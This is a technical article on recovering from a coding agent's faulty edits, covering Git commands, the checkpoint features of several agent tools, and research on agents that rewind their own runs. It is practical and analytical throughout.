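Git can undo a stuck agent's edits if someone committed the earlier version. Many coding agents also save their own checkpoints. These can restore uncommitted work, but they often miss changes the agent made by running shell commands.

### The three versions of a file

A Git commit stores a snapshot of every tracked file, with an author, a message and a link to the previous commit. Willison describes a commit as a bundle of changes, and people usually read it that way. Git works out those changes by comparing the commit's snapshot with the previous one.

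According to *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of the official Git book, Git manages three versions of a project at once. These are the latest commit on the current branch (`HEAD`), the proposed next commit (the index, which `git add` updates), and the working files on disk. The billing program's date function could therefore have the month first in the latest commit, the day first in the index, and six special cases on disk.

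The recovery commands differ mainly in which of these versions they overwrite. `git restore dates.py` replaces the file on disk with the version in the index or, with `--source`, the version in any commit the user names. `git reset --soft` only moves the branch back. By default, `git reset` also resets the index, and with `--hard` it overwrites the working files too.

| Command | Effect on the branch | Uncommitted edits to tracked files | Untracked files |
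|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore dates.py` | None | Discards unstaged edits to that file | Leaves them |
| `git reset --soft` or `--mixed` | Drops later commits | Keeps them | Leaves them |
| `git reset --hard` | Drops later commits | Destroys them | Leaves them, unless one is in the way of a tracked file |
| `git revert` | Adds a cancelling commit | Keeps them, or refuses to run if they interfere | Leaves them |
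| `git clean -f` | None | Keeps them | Deletes them, except ignored files |

A hard reset is dangerous because it discards uncommitted edits. If a user resets too far, the reflog still lists the dropped commits, and `git reset --hard HEAD@{1}` undoes the reset but doesn't restore those edits. Each copy of the repository has its own reflog, and Git eventually deletes old entries, by default after 30 days for commits that the branch no longer contains.

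A hard reset leaves untracked files in place, even when the user wants them gone. Agents often create small scripts and extra tests while they look for a bug. If one of those tests remains, the test runner may pick it up and report a failure in code that no longer exists. `git clean -n` lists what `git clean -f` would delete, and running it first helps avoid losing needed files, since Git keeps no copy of them.

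### Keeping the agent in its own folder

A separate branch keeps an agent's commits away from the main version, but the user and the agent still share one set of working files. If both edit the billing program at once, their uncommitted edits are mixed together, and a hard reset destroys both sets.

A worktree avoids this. It is a second folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch, index and working files:

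```
git worktree add -b agent-dates ../billing-agent
```

The agent works in `billing-agent` while the user works in the original folder, so nobody has to work out which stray files came from the agent. If the attempt fails, `git worktree remove --force ../billing-agent` deletes the agent's folder, including uncommitted and untracked files, and `git branch -D agent-dates` deletes the branch.

An agent's worktree shares a repository with the user's folder, so if the agent deletes a branch or drops a stash, the user loses it too. Git also doesn't stop the agent from writing to other folders. A new worktree lacks files that Git ignores, such as local settings, so the program may not run there until someone copies them over.

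### A worked recovery

Suppose the agent committed each step of its work on the billing program to a branch called `dates`, and a payroll test now fails. The test passed yesterday, and `main` still points to yesterday's version. `git log --oneline` lists the commits, newest first:

```
e90d486 (HEAD -> dates) Add a spreadsheet export
71fe3ac Show due dates on invoices
c25b9d0 Read dates with the day first
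8e03fa6 Move the date function to dates.py
4b7d1e2 Add the company logo to invoices
9c1e4a0 (main) Yesterday's version
```

The agent has also left an uncommitted edit and an untracked helper script. Before changing anything, the user saves all of it on a side branch:

```
git switch -c rescue
git add -A
git commit -m "Everything as the agent left it"
git switch dates
```

The first command creates the branch `rescue` and carries the uncommitted work to it. The next two commit that work, including the helper script. The last returns to `dates`, where the working files now match the agent's fifth commit. The user can now try a hard reset without losing anything except changes to ignored files, which `git add -A` skips.

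Next, the user looks for the commit that broke the test:

```
git bisect start dates main
git bisect run pytest tests/test_payroll.py
git bisect reset
```

The first line gives Git a bad version and then a good one. Git might then test the second commit, which passes, followed by the fourth and the third, which fail. It reports `c25b9d0` as the first bad commit, so `8e03fa6` is the last good one. The final command returns to the `dates` branch.

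This search can go wrong if the test is newer than some of the commits. `pytest` also reports an error when it can't find the test file, and `git bisect run` would count those older commits as bad. Keeping a copy of the test outside the repository prevents this.

The user can now go back to the last good commit:

```
git reset --hard 8e03fa6
```

This leaves a short history:

```
8e03fa6 (HEAD -> dates) Move the date function to dates.py
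4b7d1e2 Add the company logo to invoices
9c1e4a0 (main) Yesterday's version
```

The due dates and the spreadsheet export are also gone from this branch, but they are still on `rescue`. Running `git cherry-pick e90d486` would copy the export back as a new commit.

Or the user can cancel only the third commit:

```
git revert --no-edit c25b9d0
```

Everything then stays in the history, with one addition:

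```
3d6a5f8 (HEAD -> dates) Revert "Read dates with the day first"
e90d486 Add a spreadsheet export
71fe3ac Show due dates on invoices
c25b9d0 Read dates with the day first
8e03fa6 Move the date function to dates.py
4b7d1e2 Add the company logo to invoices
9c1e4a0 (main) Yesterday's version
```

Reverting is the better choice here, since the other four commits contain useful work. It is also safer if colleagues already have copies of the branch. But the user should check the due dates afterwards, because they rely on the same date function, which now reads the month first again. Git won't warn about that, since it reports a conflict only when later commits have changed the same lines or lines right next to them.

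In a repair loop, a reset usually makes more sense than reverting a single commit. If the fourth and fifth commits had been special cases added to patch the third, reverting only the third would leave special cases for code that no longer exists.

Neither command fixes the original invoice bug, so the user still needs a better repair and should keep `rescue` until it works.

If someone has already merged the branch into `main` with a merge commit, `git revert -m 1 <merge-commit>` undoes all the changes from that merge. Merging the same branch again won't bring those changes back, because its commits are already part of `main`'s history. To restore them, someone has to revert the revert commit first.

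### When all the changes arrive in one commit

If the agent had put all five changes into a single commit, reverting it would remove the logo, the due dates and the export along with the faulty date order. To undo only the date order, the user would have to pick it out of the commit by hand.

Git can divide a change into hunks, which are blocks of adjacent added and deleted lines. `git restore -p --source=main` shows them one at a time and lets the user choose which to undo. This helps only a little here, because the agent both moved the date function to a new file, `dates.py`, and altered it. That file doesn't exist in yesterday's version, so the combined change shows all of it as one block of new lines, without marking the line that switched the order. The user would have to compare the new function with the old one and edit it by hand. With separate commits, the move and the switch were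 easy to tell apart.

An agent could do this sorting afterwards with `git reset HEAD~1`, which removes the bundled commit but keeps its edits on disk, so the agent can commit them again in smaller pieces. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, July 2026) tested how well agents do this.

The researchers searched 10 Python projects, including pytest and Flask, for series of two to eight commits by one developer, with at most 48 hours between consecutive commits. They merged each series into one large change, which gave them 800 test cases. The agent received the merged change and the code from before it, but none of the commit history, and had to assign every hunk to a commit.

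The median case had 12 hunks in 6 files. Sorting the hunks by file isn't enough to group them into commits, because in 35.4% of cases at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and 59.5% of the developers' own commits touched more than one file.

Almost all the proposed commits applied in order without conflicts, but this test is easy to pass, since a single commit containing all the changes would pass it too. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the agents' groupings with the developers' using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of hunks belongs in the same commit. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and random grouping scores about 0.

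In 151 cases they could also run tests. They took the finished code, removed one proposed commit at a time, and recorded which tests failed. If an agent splits one feature between two commits, removing either breaks the same test, so they calculated the share of test failures that only one commit's removal caused.

| Who grouped the changes | Agreement with the developers (0 to 1) | Test failures confined to one commit |
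|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.459 | 91.7% |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 | 87.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 | 78.0% |
| The original developers | 1 (by definition) | 92.2% |

The agreement scores look poor. Simply making one commit per file scored 0.340, better than two of the four agents. But part of the gap must be a matter of taste, because there is often more than one sensible way to divide a change, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 agreed with each other (0.591) more than either did with the developers.

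The test failures matter more to someone who wants to undo one change, and by that measure GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the developers. Putting everything in a single commit would give a perfect confinement figure, because every failure would be confined to that commit. But removing GPT-5.4's commits also broke fewer tests, 4.3% on average, compared with 9.4% for the single commit.

So a good agent can probably split most bundled changes into commits that a person could undo separately. It's less clear how often this would work outside these 151 cases. Lin and colleagues ran only tests that the change had modified, so a removal could have broken other features unnoticed. They also applied reversed patches to the finished code instead of running `git revert`.

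Weaker agents struggled most with large changes. On the hardest fifth of the cases, Kimi's agreement score fell to 0.120, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.414. Kimi also left out hunks or assigned them twice in 250 of its 800 answers, compared with two for GPT-5.4. Hints about which hunks depended on each other raised the scores of MiniMax and Kimi by 0.075 and 0.049 but did not raise those of the two stronger models. The typical mistakes were grouping unrelated hunks from the same file and attaching a test to whichever edit was nearest. Models newer than GPT-5.4 are already in use and may well do better.

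All 800 cases were finished work by experienced developers. Code left by repeated failed repairs would contain half-removed special cases that don't belong in any sensible commit, and nobody has tested whether agents can sort those. Lin and colleagues excluded commits made during a session because those commits mix the organisation of the work with misunderstandings and wrong turns.

But those messy commits are useful for rollback, since you can return to any of them. An agent can commit after every step on its own branch and tidy the history before anyone merges it. This fits Willison's advice to treat a project's history as "a deliberately authored story" rather than a permanent record of what happened.

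### How built-in checkpoints work

Git only helps if someone commits, and people forget. Checkpoints save a copy without being asked. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, surveyed 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by what they restore:

- Some save only the agent's own state, such as its conversation, finished tasks and intermediate results. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, do this, and leave the project's files as they are.
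- Others save the project's files, often along with the conversation. Most coding agents belong here, including Claude Code, Cline and Gemini CLI.
- A few save a whole machine. E2B, which rents out isolated environments for agents, briefly pauses one and records its files, its memory and its running programs. A developer has to request each snapshot and can later start new environments from it.

Several coding agents save files in a hidden second Git repository, often called a shadow repository, to keep their snapshots out of the user's Git history. This works because Git can store its own data in a different folder from the files it tracks. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, that program keeps its shadow repository in the user's home directory and adds a snapshot each time the user approves an edit. It also saves the conversation and the pending edit, so after a restore the user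 can approve, change or drop the edit. Checkpointing is off by default.

A hidden repository may not hold every file in the folder. Docker's agent copies the project's ignore rules, so its snapshots leave out ignored files, and it also skips new files larger than 2 MiB. Projects usually tell Git to ignore the file with local passwords and settings, to avoid publishing it by accident. If an agent overwrites that file, neither Git nor Docker's snapshots can restore it.

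### Four coding agents compared

The table compares four tools, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's documentation, Cline's *Checkpoints* and Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes*.

| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | What the user can restore | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | Not tracked |
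| Cursor | Before the agent makes significant changes | Files (conversation not mentioned) | Not mentioned |
| Cline | After every tool use, including shell commands | Files, conversation or both | Saved, if they affect project files |
| Visual Studio Code | Before each request | Files and conversation together | Not reversed |

The timing of checkpoints matters most when the agent writes a good version and then spoils it. In the Django run described earlier, Qwen3-32B wrote the correct fix at step 34 and overwrote it at step 48. If both edits had followed a single prompt, restoring a checkpoint from before that prompt would have removed the fix along with the damage. Cline would have saved a snapshot just after step 34, but the user would have to find it among dozens, although Cline can show what changed at each one. Saving this often also takes storage and can slow Cline down in very large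 projects.

### What shell commands leave behind

Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes made with its file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which describes the same feature for developers building their own agents, lists only three such tools, for writing files, editing files and editing notebooks. Rewinding deletes files that the agent created with these tools, while a Git reset would leave them in place if they were untracked. Rewinding doesn't undo changes the agent made by running commands.

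This can leave the project in a state that never existed. Suppose the agent renames the billing program's date function with the editing tool, then uses one `sed` text-replacement command to update the 20 other files that call it. When the user rewinds, the function gets its old name back, but the 20 files still use the new one, so the program fails everywhere it reads a date. If someone had committed yesterday's version, `git status` would list those files and `git restore .` would repair them.

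Agents routinely use commands like this to move files, reformat code or install packages. Nous Research's agent Hermes takes a snapshot before commands it recognises as destructive, including `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`, but its list doesn't include Python scripts that rewrite files. Hermes saves at most one checkpoint per folder per turn, so if a command goes wrong late in a long turn, the snapshot may be from much earlier in the turn.

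Saving the whole folder would catch all of these changes, but restoring it would also wipe out anything the user had edited in the meantime. GitHub seems to have run into this with Copilot CLI. In June 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding reset the entire workspace, including the user's own edits, and deleted every file created since the snapshot. By September, GitHub described a different design that restores only files Copilot had changed. (The September page still carries the old warning, which contradicts the rest of it.)

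The new design skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. This protects the user's edits, but if the user has corrected even one typo in a file, all of Copilot's changes to that file stay. Copilot CLI reports how many files it restored and names any it skipped, and someone should read that message before assuming the rollback worked.

Checkpoints can also miss edits made by subagents, which are agents that the main agent gives part of a job. In Claude Code, rewinding usually doesn't undo these edits, and Anthropic recommends using Git for them. A Cursor user reported in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* (2026) that a rollback reverted only the main agent's changes. Claude Code also skips files that are links to other files, and shows a warning when it does. In all four tools in the table, restoring project files doesn't undo effects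 on outside services, though Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include connected databases.

### Restoring the conversation as well

Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files and the conversation separately. Cline recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was useful but the code broke something, and restoring both when the agent misunderstood the request.

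Restoring only the conversation is the riskiest option after a failed repair, because the bad edits stay in the files but the agent loses its record of making them. Pakhomov and colleagues set up a similar situation in their grid experiment, and models did worse when the researchers removed an error from the history but left it in the grid. Restoring only the conversation makes more sense when the code is fine and the user wants to phrase the next request differently.

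If the user restores only the files, the agent keeps its knowledge of what failed, but also the wrong diagnosis that led to the failed change. Rewinding the conversation as well removes both. Claude Code and Copilot CLI then put the old prompt back in the input box, where the user can add a sentence about what the agent tried and why it failed. In Claude Code, the user can also restore the files and then have the failed part of the conversation summarized, with instructions about what to keep.

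### Why a commit is still worth making

Anthropic and Cursor tell users to keep using Git for permanent history. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Checkpoints can also fail. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Revert changes not actually reverting* (2026) confirmed a bug that stopped the revert button from restoring files properly for some users.

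The reply suggested running `git commit -am "checkpoint"` before each session and `git checkout .` to undo the agent's work afterwards. This is good advice, but it doesn't fully handle new files. The `-a` option includes only files that Git already tracks, so the commit omits any file the user has just created, and Git can't restore that file if the agent overwrites it. Running `git add -A` before the commit fixes this. `git checkout .` also leaves behind any new files that the agent created.

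## Letting the agent rewind its own work

With most of the checkpoint tools above, a person has to notice the damage, choose a checkpoint and restore it. Several research systems let the agent do this itself during a run. The agent then has to decide when to abandon its current attempt, how far back to go, and what to remember from the abandoned attempt.

Each decision can go wrong. If the agent working on the billing program rewinds at the first failing payroll test, it may throw away a repair that needed one more line. If it goes back only as far as the latest special case, the switched date order stays in the shared function. And if it keeps no record of what it tried, it will probably switch the order again.

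### A rewind step by step

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, define a checkpoint as a pair:

d(t) = (c(t), s(t))

Here c(t) is the agent's context just before the model chooses step t, and s(t) is the state of the environment at that moment. In the paper's system, also called AgentRewind, the environment is the files in the project folder.

Suppose the billing agent read the shared function at step 6, switched the date order at step 7 and spent steps 8 to 20 adding special cases. A rewind would go roughly like this:

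1. Throughout the run, AgentRewind logs every model reply and tool result. After each one it saves the project's files in a separate Git repository outside the folder.
2. The agent submits its work, and a checker reports that the payroll dates are wrong. The report also asks the agent to decide whether to keep repairing or go back.
3. The agent asks for a list of checkpoints. It gets up to 80, each with a summary of what the model did next and which files changed.
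4. It chooses the checkpoint just before step 7 and writes a note to take back with it. The note might say that switching the order fixes invoices but breaks payroll, so each needs its own setting.
5. AgentRewind ends the current process. It restores the files that the agent changed or deleted after that point and removes the ones it created.
6. A new process rebuilds the context from the log, without calling the model or running any command again. If an early command contacted an outside service, it doesn't do so twice.
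7. AgentRewind adds the new note and any notes from earlier rewinds to the context, and the model chooses a new step 7.

The agent can rewind as many times as it likes.

### Continuing, restarting and rewinding

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task has an ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a checker reports the first requirement that fails, and the agent can keep working. A run succeeds when the work meets every requirement and fails after five submissions in a row that fail the same requirement. There was no limit on steps, time or tokens.

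The order of work often matters. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's whole history and recover colleagues' lost commits, which no branch points to any more. Cleaning the history permanently deletes those commits, so the agent has to recover them first.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four ways an agent could respond to a failed submission. The agent could continue from its current state, or restart with the original files and a record of its earlier failures. It could also continue under a safety review, in which a small second model blocked any action it classified as unsafe, or it could rewind. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

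| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restarting | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continuing with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewinding | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, rewinding solved 25.6 percentage points more tasks than continuing, but restarting also solved 15.8 points more than continuing. With GPT-5.4 mini, rewinding's lead over restarting was not statistically significant. Some of the difference between rewinding and restarting may come from the information each agent had, since the restarted agent received a record compiled from the checker's output, while the rewinding agent wrote its own note to carry forward.

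A task on the astronomy library Astropy shows what each strategy can lose. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair how the library handled FITS files, a format for astronomical images, and then generate a catalogue of a set of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test whether the library rejected them, and the agent had to leave those unchanged.

The continuing agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue generator with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library rejected as it should, but their contents didn't match the originals. The run met 9 of the 10 requirements.

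Restarting restored the original files every time but discarded the finished repairs. Over 26 restarts the agent failed in various ways, such as damaging the test files again or leaving out a changelog entry. The last attempt met 8 requirements.

The rewinding agent made the same mistake with the generator. It then went back to the point just before it ran the generator, which kept the repaired library and restored the six files. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done, and this time the agent chose the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

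Running `git restore` on six files would also have undone that damage, if someone had committed them. But 76 of the 82 MettleBench tasks contain no Git repository, so an agent that overwrites a file can't recover the earlier version unless it made a copy. Some tasks also involve operations that the tools performing them can't undo, such as deleting a database column. Those operations are routine in this kind of engineering work, but the missing repositories probably make continuing look worse than it would in a project with regular commits.

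The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, support this suspicion. GPT-5.4 solved 83.1% of its 89 tasks by rewinding, 78.7% by continuing and 70.8% by restarting. Rewinding's lead over continuing amounts to four tasks. Restarting did worse than continuing, although it had clearly beaten continuing on MettleBench.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared rewinding with continuing from identical starting points. They took 50 runs that had ended in five identical failures, copied the files and context of each, and told the agent to try a different approach. Rewinding rescued 15 runs (30%) and continuing rescued 4 (8%), so most stayed stuck either way. This is good evidence that a stuck agent should rewind, though the sample contains only runs where continuing had already failed.

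An agent with no token limit can rewind many times. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) instead gave each method the same budget of a million tokens, and rewinding solved fewer cases than starting over. Graviet and Shah ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times on each of five tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Up to three fresh attempts solved 17 of the 25 cases, while one attempt followed by up to two continuations from saved snapshots solved 6.

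Their system was cruder than AgentRewind. A program chose the snapshots using simple signals such as file edits and test activity, and each new agent started in the restored machine with an empty context. The first attempt and its continuations shared the budget, so either could run out of tokens before finishing. When a snapshot contained a plausible but wrong repair, the new agent often kept editing around it. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots they tested, so the result is more credible because it goes against his employer's interest.

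In a separate test on one of these tasks, returning to a snapshot recovered 67% of failed first attempts, while fresh attempts at that task succeeded 38% of the time. On another task, returning to a snapshot recovered only 13%.

### Restoring files, context and memory together

Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on MettleBench again.

| Version | Tasks solved |
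|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| Continuing, with no rewind | 62.2% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Rewinding the conversation without restoring the files was much worse than never rewinding. This confirms that restoring only the conversation is dangerous, because the bad edits stay in the files but the agent no longer has a record of them.

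Rewinding without the note also did worse than continuing. These runs used a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output. An agent that returns to the same files and text will therefore tend to make the same choice again, while one that continues can at least see what failed.

Restoring the files but not the agent's context worked only slightly better than letting the agent continue without rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the actions and conclusions from the failed attempt, still in the agent's context, interfered with its later decisions.

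Graviet and Shah used snapshots to restore the whole machine, but the new agent received neither the old context nor a note, so their poor result is less surprising. In one case, an agent in a restored machine used about 190,000 tokens, some of them to learn how the project worked. A successful fresh attempt used about 90,000.

Full snapshots did much better on a task that Graviet and Shah built themselves, in which the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the repository. With 200,000 tokens left, agents starting from a full snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 attempts. Agents starting from only the saved code changes, or from nothing, never solved it. In the one failure from a snapshot, the agent had the database but declared the task finished without applying the last change to it.

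AgentRewind would rewind the project's files but not such a database. Even inside the project folder, it doesn't save files with passwords and local settings. If the folder is a Git repository, as most real projects are, a rewind restores the working files but leaves the agent's commits in the history. Only two of the benchmark's 82 tasks used a Git repository this way, so it barely tested this case.

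### Deciding when to stop

In the AgentRewind experiments, the agent decided whether to go back after receiving a message from the checker. The message reported that its work was wrong, named the first unmet requirement and suggested that it consider rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on outside validation to recognise a stalled run. An agent working on a billing program without a payroll test would get no such message. The 87.8% therefore measures how well GPT-5.4 recovers after being told that its work is wrong, and agents often fail to detect that on their own.

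Another system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, leaves this decision to a reviewer. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer and the agent use the same model. The agent can request a rewind at any time by giving a reason, but the request only triggers a review. The reviewer also examines the run on a schedule, in case the agent is stuck and hasn't requested a rewind.

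If the reviewer lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of the next review, ρ, from 0 to 1. The number of steps until that review is then:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

The researchers set L_min to 4 and L_max to 8. A run that looks healthy (ρ = 0) gets eight steps before the next review, one that looks worrying (ρ = 1) gets four, and one rated 0.75 gets five.

The reviewer is instructed to favour continuing over rewinding. If an action failed because the agent skipped a preparatory step, for example, the agent can usually take that step without rewinding. The reviewer should order a rewind when the agent keeps repeating itself, has stopped learning anything new, or is following a plan that can't reach the goal.

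Yu and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, none of which involve software development: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. Averaged over the three, the system solved 47.0% of tasks with Qwen3-14B, compared with 39.2% for a plain agent. With DeepSeek-V3 it solved 69.4%, compared with 62.9%, and with the newer Qwen3.8-27B it solved 76.5%, compared with 71.9%. Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with a written reflection, came closer with Qwen3.8-27B at 73.5%, and on GAIA it did slightly better than rewinding.

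They also removed or changed parts of the system and tested each version on ScienceWorld.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.7% | 79.7% |
| Reviews only when the agent asks | 34.3% | 73.4% |
| Reviews only on the adjustable schedule | 34.3% | 70.1% |
| Both kinds of review, but at fixed intervals | 36.9% | 76.4% |
| Always restarts from the beginning | 35.8% | 71.6% |
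| Chooses a checkpoint in one stage instead of two | 36.2% | 72.0% |
| Keeps the memory but never rewinds | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Rewinds but gives the agent no memory | 35.4% | 74.2% |

These choices made little difference for the small model. One percentage point is about three tasks, so most of the differences in that column are too small to mean much. With Qwen3.8-27B, using only one kind of review lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that reviews started by the agent and scheduled reviews catch different problems.

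More frequent rewinding didn't help. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent averaged 1.17 rewinds per task and solved 69.0% of tasks when reviews came at fixed intervals, compared with 0.92 rewinds and 76.8% on the adjustable schedule.

An unnecessary rewind also carries a small risk of losing a good repair. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 178 runs in which Qwen3-Coder-30B had fixed a bug from SWE-bench Verified. They returned the agent to a point before its first edit to the source code and let it continue without new guidance. The agent then failed in 10 of the 178 runs (5.6%).

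### Deciding how far to go back

Yu and colleagues' rule is to choose the latest checkpoint that removes the obstacle. Their system first marks a stretch of the run, from step l to step u, that probably contains the mistake. It then compares short descriptions of the saved states in that stretch and picks:

r = max { i : l ≤ i ≤ u, and the obstacle is absent at checkpoint i }

In the billing program, the obstacle is the switched date order, which is present at every checkpoint after step 7. The rule selects the checkpoint just before that step. Reverting to it removes the switch and all the special cases but keeps what the agent learned in steps 1 to 6.

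Rewinding to a poorly chosen point can be worse than not rewinding at all. For Qwen3.8-27B on ScienceWorld, always restarting solved 71.6% of tasks and choosing a checkpoint in one stage solved 72.0%, while keeping the memory and never rewinding solved 75.6%. Restarting should always remove the obstacle, so it probably did worse because the agent had to repeat earlier work within a limit of 100 steps.

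The rule works best when the obstacle is visible in the saved state. In software, the obstacle may be a wrong diagnosis that the agent made before its first edit, as in many of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues examined. A checkpoint from just before that edit has clean files but still contains the wrong diagnosis.

Patel and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation on 223 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-30B. They restored each run's files and context to the agent's last recorded reasoning step before it first edited the source code. With no new guidance, the agent then solved 9 of the 223 (4.0%). When GPT-5.6 Sol first read the record up to that point and wrote a repair plan, the agent solved 79 (35.4%).

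With a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, the exact starting point made little difference. The researchers compared four starting points, using the 161 failures that they could restore and grade from every one.

| Where the agent resumed | Failures solved |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the run | 43 (26.7%) |
| At the last reasoning step before the first edit | 56 (34.8%) |
| Immediately before the first edit | 50 (31.1%) |
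| After 90% of the run | 50 (31.1%) |

None of the other resume points differed significantly from the last reasoning step. Going back part of the way mainly saved computation. A complete restart with the same plans solved 81 of the 223 failures, against 79 for resuming, but needed twice as many calls to the agent's model and 22% more tokens.

Resuming after 90% of the run worked well even though the agent had usually edited the code by then. Leaving bad edits in place was disastrous in AgentRewind, but there the agent had lost its record of making them. Here, its context still matched the files. SWE-bench repairs are also often small, so a good plan can simply replace the earlier edits.

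A more cautious policy is to go back only when a local repair fails. *HerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments in blocks of commands and saves a checkpoint after each valid block. When a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it, then reruns the repaired block from a clean checkpoint to check that the fix works without leftovers from the failed attempts. If an earlier block appears to have caused the failure, the agent restores the checkpoint before that block and discards the later ones. This approach would also suit a coding agent, since many errors are local.

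The agent needs a checkpoint to return to, but it may not need many. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured recovery time with and without particular checkpoints in a small pilot with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The first checkpoint saved about 100 seconds per task, and a second one a step later saved no measurable time. These runs had only three or four large steps, with most of the work in the first, so a long run may well benefit from more checkpoints.

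The agent's own ratings of each step's importance were a poor guide to the value of the first checkpoint. Steps with higher ratings tended to save less time (correlation −0.58). With only ten tasks, this could be chance, but it doesn't support letting an agent decide which states are worth saving.

### What to carry over from a failed attempt

An agent that rewinds its work needs a record of why its last attempt failed, but some of what it learned will no longer be true. After going back, the billing agent should keep the information that payroll depends on the shared function and discard any record that its helper file exists, because the rewind removed that file.

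Yu and colleagues deal with this by keeping a memory outside the checkpoints, with four parts:

- The goal, which never changes.
- Knowledge about the environment that still holds after a rewind, such as which programs use the date function.
- Milestones from earlier attempts, recorded as history. The agent can reuse the route to one but mustn't assume that it has already reached it.
- An analysis of why the latest attempt failed, which replaces the previous analysis.

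The memory leaves out the current state, which the agent gets from the restored checkpoint. Each explanation of a failure must also state the conditions under which it happened. For example, "Changing the date function doesn't work" would discourage the agent from ever touching the function, while "Changing the date function breaks payroll while both parts use the same setting" lets it try the change again under other conditions.

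The reviewer can still draw the wrong lesson. In one ALFWorld run, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The memory recorded that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth.

The system rewound nine times, and six of those rewinds led to the same checkpoint, where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth rewind went back far enough that the agent was no longer holding it, but the memory still contained advice against using the cloth, so the agent picked up the towel again. The run used up its 100 steps without success. The model choosing the checkpoints treated the number of earlier failed returns to a checkpoint as a reason to choose it, although that number was included to discourage repeats.

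A lesson can also be true but useless. In a ScienceWorld task, DeepSeek-V3 found a recipe with the instruction to mix paper with red paint. After its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, the lesson in its memory was to find "the correct name or method". Over 14 rewinds, the agent read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 ways of looking at or picking up the paper, but it never used the command `mix`.

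Patel and colleagues' results also suggest that an agent often can't come up with the missing idea itself. When they told Qwen3-Coder that its reasoning might have caused the failure and asked it to reconsider, it solved 5.8% of the failed runs, hardly more than with no message. It solved 5.4% when given a plan from a separate copy of the same model, 13.9% with a plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35.4% with one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

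GPT-5.4's notes to itself in AgentRewind worked much better than those of Qwen3-Coder-30B. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, but it also had a checker that reported which requirement had failed after every submission, while Qwen3-Coder had only its old context. An agent that rewinds without new information seems likely to reach the same result again.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents had to repair mistakes without rewinding. The researchers tested 12 models on customer service and everyday app tasks, not programming, in which an agent had just made an error, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Overall, the models corrected 2% of errors without help. That rate stayed at 2% when the researchers told the model that an error had occurred or pointed to the action responsible, and rose to 11% when they gave specific repair guidance.

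These rates are low partly because 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest model in the comparison, did much better than the average. It corrected the error, finished the task and met the other requirements, such as telling the user, in 16% of cases without help and 27% with guidance. With guidance, it did so for 54% of the errors that had a known fix.

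GPT-6.1-sol is also newer than the models used in the rewinding experiments, which were GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models. A stronger model should need fewer rewinds but may make better use of them. On ScienceWorld, Yu and colleagues' system scored 5.3 points higher than a plain agent with Qwen3-14B, 8.9 higher with DeepSeek-V3 and 9.6 higher with Qwen3.8-27B.

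## What restoring files cannot undo

Even rewinding to a well-chosen checkpoint restores only what that checkpoint contains. An agent with a terminal can also make changes outside it, such as altering a database, sending a payment or publishing a password. If a billing agent emails 200 invoices with the wrong date, restoring yesterday's code will not unsend the emails.

### Five kinds of effect

How hard an effect is to reverse depends mostly on where it happened and who has a copy of the earlier state.

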